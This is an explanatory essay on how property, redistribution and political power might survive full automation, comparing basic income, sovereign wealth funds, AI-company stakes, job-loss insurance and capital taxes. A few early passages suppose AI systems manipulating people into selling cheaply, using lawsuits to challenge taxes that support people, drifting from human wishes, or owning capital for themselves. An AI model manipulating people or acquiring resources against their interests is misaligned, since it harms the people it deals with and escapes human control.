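Owners could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. An AI system that understood people far better than they understood themselves might persuade them to sell too cheaply or sign contracts they couldn't understand. The law already protects young children from such deals, and adults might need similar protection. That would make their property safer but limit what they could do with it. A reader commenting on Patel's post adds that AI systems might use lawsuits rather than revolt to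 challenge the taxes that support people.

None of this would happen if developers built AI systems that reliably obeyed national law. Property could then survive out of habit, much as it survives a change of government, without relying on AI systems fearing one another. Assadi expects the first highly capable systems to be easy to align with human wishes, but thinks later ones could drift away from them. Even obedient AI systems would not guarantee that human property is respected, because they would also obey a government that changed the law.

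### Governments that do not need their people

A common argument is that governments protect people whose work and taxes they need. In the version Trammell and Patel summarise, industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and democracy followed. If AI takes away workers' economic power, they could lose their political power too.

Oil-rich states are the usual evidence. A government that depends on taxes has to keep people working and persuade them to pay, which gives those people bargaining power. If it gets its revenue from oil instead, it mainly needs to control the wells and the army. From the late 1990s, oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor. Teodoro Obiang, who had taken power in a coup in 1979, remained president throughout the boom.

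Other oil states have treated their citizens much better. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. Qatar's citizens also live well, but they have little formal power over their government. In a 2024 referendum, they voted to end elections to the legislative council, three years after the first election.

Qatar also shows that doing necessary work is not enough to gain political rights. Its migrant workers cannot vote or claim most benefits citizens receive. Their work is essential, but each of them is easy to replace and the state can send them home. Workers gain leverage when they can organise and refuse to work, and the migrants have little chance to do either.

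Oil states are therefore only a rough guide to full automation. Their history suggests that income from machines could support people well or hardly at all, depending largely on who controlled the government when the money arrived. A long-established democracy would start in a better position than Equatorial Guinea did. But even oil states need human soldiers, police and officials, which a fully automated state would not need.

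### People who are supported without working

Rich democracies already spend a great deal on people who don't work. Barnett and colleagues argue that as countries grow richer, they consistently spend more on people for whom employment is hardest and least useful, such as the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children. Children also received more protection as they became less useful as workers. They once worked on farms from as young as five, but when machines made families rich enough to do without children's wages, governments outlawed most child labour and built schools.

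The Mechanize founders also doubt that the rich could stop redistribution. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. Most rich countries tax high incomes at higher rates, and social programmes are typically the largest items in their budgets. The founders argue that if the rich could coordinate to end these policies, they would have done so long ago.

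This is good evidence that a government can support people whose work it doesn't need, but weaker evidence that it would do so if it needed nobody's work. Children grow up to be workers, and most pensioners used to be workers. Both groups have relatives who work, pay taxes and vote. The rich have also had to live alongside workers who could strike, and to rely on human officials and police.

The reader who replied to Patel argued that groups rarely, if ever, keep their political power after losing all their economic power, and gave Europe's aristocracy as an example. Pensioners are only a partial exception, because although many have stopped working, they still own a good deal and belong to families that earn wages.

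Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make redistribution politically easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than income from work. Easier redistribution would help people who own nothing, but voters might feel free to take much of a large holding from those who were relying on it.

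### Power that does not come from work

People might keep some power over the state even if it no longer needed their work. Trammell and Patel distinguish between being needed for production and being able to cause destruction. Workers who can't threaten to stop producing might still be able to threaten serious damage, and AI could give many more people that ability, for example by helping them engineer viruses.

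They argue that, with some imagination, a society could share out enough real power for everyone to have a say in its laws, without relying on blackmail or letting anyone cripple the world. They compare this to exercise. When machines took over physical work, people became less fit, and the remedy was to go to the gym rather than back to the fields.

In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The state didn't depend on its citizens' taxes, but it could not be sure of controlling them if they revolted. This suggests that the threat of unrest can lead a government to spend a lot of money on its citizens.

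That leverage could disappear. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a government with a robotic army but no popular support could still put down a revolution. In a comment under their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that engineered viruses mostly endanger people, not states that run on machines. If ordinary people did pose a serious threat, the state would have a reason to watch them more closely or reduce their numbers.

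According to the same comment, humans control the state partly through the economy, but also because they do the government's thinking, staff its army and police, vote, and can revolt. AI could weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaced workers. A country could pass laws to slow this down, for example by requiring human judges and soldiers, but its courts would then be slower and its army weaker than those of a rival that automated both.

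## Ways to give more people a holding

Under full automation, people without property would depend on whatever the state or richer people chose to give them, and half of American households own almost no shares. Politicians, companies and economists have proposed several ways to give people who own little or nothing a claim on what machines produce. Taxpayers or current shareholders would have to pay for most of these proposals, and a later government could cancel some much more easily than others.

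### From cash to direct control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. A universal basic income gives very little, because the state pays everyone cash and people can influence companies only by voting for governments that tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state itself owns shares, so it can vote at shareholder meetings and still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives people their own assets, so they can vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state. The proposal that gives people the most control would also give each citizen a switch that could direct or shut down particular machines.

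| Proposal | What a person receives | Who pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Taxpayers | A later government cuts it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Politicians divert the money |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | People sell too cheaply, or companies pay no dividends |
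| Direct control | A switch for certain machines | Whoever owned the machines before | Accidents, sabotage, or new machines without switches |

The ranking is rough. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of separate owners could, and owners of non-voting shares would have no say.

A basic income of $12,000 a year for every American would cost about $4.1 trillion, or 13% of current US output. If output grew by 30% a year and the payment never rose, it would cost less than 1% of output after ten years, and people living on it would have fallen far behind those who owned shares. The government could prevent this by setting the payment at a fixed percentage of output.

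The switches are meant to let citizens stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can today by going on strike. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly as an illustration and warn that it would be very dangerous if done badly. A hacker who gained control of enough switches could black out a city. Citizens would also lose this leverage if companies could build replacement machines without switches.

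### Cash or assets

People who receive cash can buy shares or a family farm with it, or buy no assets if they trust that the next payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho accept the usual case for letting people choose, but they see reasons why the state might hand out assets instead. People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership could also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. A large fund could also buy into private companies and vote as a bloc, which small savers can't easily do.

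These reasons favour different policies. If people would save too little, the state has to stop them from selling what it gives them. If the advantage comes from size, one public fund would do better than millions of private accounts. But people would then depend on the state to keep paying them, and private holdings are supposed to reduce that dependence.

When people are free to sell their shares, ownership can become concentrated, as it did in Russia. Starting in 1992, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply during a severe economic crisis or put them into funds that collapsed. After further sales to insiders, a small group of businessmen owned much of Russian industry.

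If people are banned from selling their shares, they get an income from them only if the company pays dividends. A fund could get around this by selling a few shares each year on its members' behalf. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might instead have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital, much as Americans can't withdraw their Social Security money while they are young.

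### How Norway's and Alaska's funds work

Norway puts the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. According to The Fulcrum, the fund now holds $2.1 trillion and contributes more to the national budget than oil profits do. Its holdings equal about $375,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $11,000 per person, through the ordinary budget, which pays for things like hospitals and schools. Norwegians have no personal shares in the fund to sell or leave to their children.

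Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into a savings fund. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 per resident. The state can withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, which is roughly $5,000 per resident. But the cash dividend in 2025 was only $1,000, because most of the money went to the state government.

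In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend from the state's public fund. The state's supreme court ruled that he could, so Alaskans have no guaranteed right to a larger payment. The fund was still intact, which shows that a public fund can keep its wealth while the people it was meant to support receive less of it.

Both funds began with oil revenue that already belonged to the state. A government that wanted to own AI companies would first have to get the shares from someone else.

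### Plans for public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would use a one-time tax to take half of the largest AI companies' stock. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026), and any new AI company that later reached that level, according to Newsday. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could use its shareholder votes to block harmful decisions.

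Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The fund would hold about $20,600 per person, so it would have to pay out about 5% a year. Alphabet and Meta have been paying dividends worth less than 1% of their share price, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares every year. Even a 30% return would yield only about $6,200 per person a year, so the fund would have to be more than six times as large before each person could live on $40,000 a year.

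Existing shareholders, including people who save through pensions and index funds, would pay. Someone with $10,000 in these companies would lose about $5,000 and get it back in roughly five years of payments. The office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but payments to the public would still shrink.

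The sales threshold might also encourage owners to keep their companies small or move them abroad, since the owners of a company with $199 million in sales would lose half of the company if its sales rose slightly. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would push AI companies overseas and make American ones less competitive. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

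OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. According to its document, quoted by Moneywise, the fund could invest in both AI companies and the firms that use AI, and policymakers and AI companies would work out how to finance it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

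By July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5% stake, on the understanding that other leading developers would do the same. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the others had said they would take part. On Sanders's valuation, 5% of the same companies would be worth about $2,000 per American and pay each person about $100 a year. Anthropic has supported what it calls "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

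| Plan | What the public would hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump accounts | $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |
| US sovereign wealth fund | Not specified | President Trump ordered plans in February 2025 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies | Not law as of late August 2026 |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of leading AI developers | Preliminary talks in July 2026 |
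| British sovereign AI fund | £500 million to invest, mainly in start-ups | Launched in 2026 |

The British fund is meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI, and comes to only about £7 per resident.

The US government already owns shares in more than a dozen companies, including 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, according to the American Action Forum. The income goes to the government but is not set aside for any specific purpose, and no existing rule would direct income from AI shares to people who had lost their jobs, according to Fortune (2026). A government stake therefore helps people without property only if a law also directs the income to them.

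Owning shares could also make the government a worse regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. The stake would be worth less than $200 per American, but officials deciding whether to stop the release of a dangerous model would know that a delay could cost the government billions.

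### Investment accounts for children

Among the American plans, only Trump accounts already give individuals assets of their own. The government deposits $1,000 for each eligible child, which is invested in low-cost funds that mainly hold US shares. The child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes an idea, reported by Semafor, to add shares in AI companies to the accounts.

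Over 18 years, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 at a 5% return, enough to pay $120 a year. At 30%, it would grow to $112,000, enough to pay nearly $34,000 a year. The deposit could therefore give a child a substantial income if returns became very high early enough, but would make little difference otherwise.

Families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 5% return, a child whose parents added the maximum every year would have about $143,000 at 18, sixty times as much as a child who received only the government's deposit. Adults get no deposit, even though many would lose their wages before today's babies grew up.

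### Insurance against losing work to machines

Hanson proposes that workers buy protection in advance instead of relying on the government to rescue them later. A trustee would hold the assets from the start, so the plan doesn't need an insurance company, which might go bankrupt.

The organisers would define the event that triggers a payment. Hanson suggests a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years and before a set date. The trustee would buy a broad fund of the world's shares, bonds and property, and split each unit into a "jobs lost" ticket and a "jobs kept" ticket. If the event happens in time, the "jobs lost" ticket turns into the whole unit; otherwise the "jobs kept" ticket does, so the two together are always worth one unit.

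Workers would buy the "jobs lost" tickets. If a unit of the fund costs $100 and buyers think there is a 10% chance that machines will take most jobs, a ticket might cost about $10. A worker who spent $1,000 would own $10,000 worth of the fund if that happened, and more if automation had raised the fund's value. Someone who lost their job early could sell their tickets, which should have risen in price by then. As the date approached, workers would switch to tickets with later dates.

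Investors would have to buy the "jobs kept" tickets for about $90. They would earn roughly an extra 1% a year over ten years if most jobs survived, and lose their whole investment if machines took most jobs. This might appeal to people who think mass automation is unlikely, or who own enough other assets to be rich even if it happened, but finding enough of these investors might be hard. Promising $100,000 to each of 160 million American workers would take $16 trillion of assets, and investors would have to put up $14.4 trillion of that.

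Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. That would cover only one year's lost pay, but someone who never worked again would need to replace the wage permanently. By the formula W = c/r, this takes $600,000 at a 5% return or $100,000 at 30%, so the insurance would cost about $6,000 or $1,000 a year.

The definition of the event could also leave workers without a payment. If participation fell only to 12%, or took eleven years to fall below 10%, their tickets would be worthless. Hanson says most of the work would be changing financial regulations that may forbid selling such tickets to ordinary workers. He suggests technology companies could buy them for their employees, and cities for their residents. People with no money to spare would need someone else to buy their tickets.

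The insurance makes sense whether or not mass automation is likely, because it costs less when the risk is lower. It would cost far more once everyone could see mass automation coming.

### Taxing capital that can move

Most of the other plans need tax revenue, and under full automation nearly all income would come from capital. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital that takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. A flat tax might not stop large fortunes from growing faster than small ones. If large fortunes earn 30% a year and small ones 25%, a 2% tax on both leaves them growing at 28% and 23%. Raising the rate on large fortunes to 7% would make both grow at 23%.

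The tax would reduce saving, which slows growth in an economy that grows by adding machines. If owners reinvested a 30% return and the government spent the revenue from a 2% tax entirely on consumption, there would be about 27% less capital after 20 years than without the tax. Trammell and Patel think the slower growth is worth it for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

One proposal is to tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. People seem to care more about their own spending than about what their heirs will have, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

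Owners could avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere, and high returns would let them do it quickly. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, it takes more than eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At 30% it takes about a year and a half, and at 100% about seven months. These times would be shorter if machines wore out quickly.

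Countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens' economies are small. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Under full automation, a haven might become too powerful to threaten. If it started with 1% of the world's capital and doubled it every year, while capital elsewhere grew by 20% a year, it would own half of the total after nine years.

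Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate, though they expect this to become harder. AI could help by detecting countries that break an agreement and by making threats of punishment more credible. Even then, capital in international waters or space would be outside any country's jurisdiction.

### Taxing land and spending

Land can't move abroad, but a tax on it can raise no more than the land earns in rent. If a site brings in $50,000 a year and the tax on it is $60,000, nobody will want to own it. Trammell and Patel argue that land taxes alone therefore couldn't limit inequality while natural resources earn only about 5% of income.

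Land taxes could still support people who own nothing. If land and other natural resources earned 5% of total income, a tax that took all of that 5% would raise about $4,500 a year per American at today's output. After a tenfold rise in output, it would raise $45,000 if the share stayed the same, or $9,000 if it fell to 1%. In practice, it is hard to separate the value of the land from the value of improvements such as an irrigation system.

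A flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, does little to discourage saving, but it would raise a smaller share of output as human spending became a smaller part of the economy. If people bought only 2.5% of output, as in the earlier example of an economy growing at 30% a year, a tax equal to half of their spending would raise 1.25% of output. The tax also would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

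### What would reduce inequality after full automation

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these policies in one model. Output depends on physical capital and on the thinking that directs it:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human thinking, and AI is software. Production needs both instructions and something to carry them out, such as a robot. Once software can replace human thinking in every essential task, companies can copy it onto every machine they have. Machines then become the scarce input, and their owners' share of income approaches 100%.

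The model's results therefore support policies that share out the machines or the income from them. The table shows the long-run results under full automation when each tax pays for a basic income.

| Policy | Does it spread ownership of capital? | Effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Falls |
| Tax on capital | No | Falls |
| Permits to build robots and computers | No | Falls |
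| Tax on land or energy | No | Falls, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | No | Falls, but less reliably |
| Tax on AI software | No | Unchanged |

A high enough tax on capital could produce the same incomes as universal basic capital, but a small group would still own all the capital. Growiec and colleagues expect these owners to move capital abroad, hide its value and lobby for lower payments. A government that sold permits before companies built machines would be harder to cheat. Universal basic capital would also rise automatically with the capital stock, as long as people could not sell their holdings. One version would base companies' contributions on their sales in the country, so moving a factory abroad would not reduce what they owed.

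The result for AI software seems to conflict with *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies bill for. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar a final customer spends. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, which would help countries that have no AI developers.

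The two papers mostly describe different periods. Irwin and colleagues consider an economy where people still do most of the consuming, while Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI loses its effect only in the long run. Growiec and colleagues' model also separates software from the computers that run it. Customers pay for both in one bill, so a token tax would also collect some of the income from the computers. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses, which could be most of the sales in a fully automated economy.

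The model also includes income that never reaches the home population. Before tax, what people in the country receive from machines is

(1 − z)rK

where r is the income from each unit of capital and z is the fraction of the capital that belongs to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. Growiec and colleagues treat the two kinds of owner as equivalent, because either way the income is lost to the people at home.

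Inequality within a group can fall when outsiders take over some of its capital. If ten people each earn $10,000 in wages and one of them also gets $900,000 from machines, that person's income is 91 times as high as anyone else's. If outsiders then take over two thirds of the machines, the ratio falls to 31, but the group's total income drops from $1 million to $400,000 and the other nine are no better off.

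The two cases differ in how people could respond. Norwegians get income from foreign machines because their fund owns shares in foreign companies, a possibility the model leaves out, but nobody can buy shares in an AI system that belongs only to itself.

### Opening AI companies to investors everywhere

Most of these plans would help the citizens of one country. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that people, pension funds and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Investors from a single foreign country might own up to about 20% of a company. The host government would still regulate the company, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Companies could also spread their data centres across several countries, so that no single government could easily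 seize them all.

Bostrom hopes that powerful people everywhere would then have a reason to defend these companies' property rights, and that rival countries would feel less pressure to race. He argues that his plan would also spread the gains more evenly than nationalisation by the United States. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so even if they all owned equal parts of a national project, its ownership would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He puts the figure for shares in general lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

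The comparison probably makes Bostrom's plan look better than it should, because founders and early investors own more of AI companies than of most others. It also doesn't show who would gain. A poor American would own part of a national project but might own nothing under open investment. Most poor people elsewhere would own nothing in either case, unless governments or charities bought shares for them, as Bostrom suggests.

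His plan might not give ordinary investors much influence either. He would allow some shares to carry 1,000 votes each, and suggests founders might get some of them. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share carried one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

A reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimise huge fortunes for people who had made AI more dangerous. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against taking money from people who followed the existing rules, but that governments could still tax enormous incomes at higher rates. Other readers doubted that foreigners would trust American promises. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still buy plenty of American assets.

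Bostrom's plan also conflicts with some proposals to give shares to people who can't afford them. Sanders's bill would take half of the AI companies' stock, which is the kind of seizure Bostrom wants governments to rule out. A government could avoid the conflict by taxing everyone at ordinary rates and using the money to buy shares for people without property, but it would have to pay the market price.
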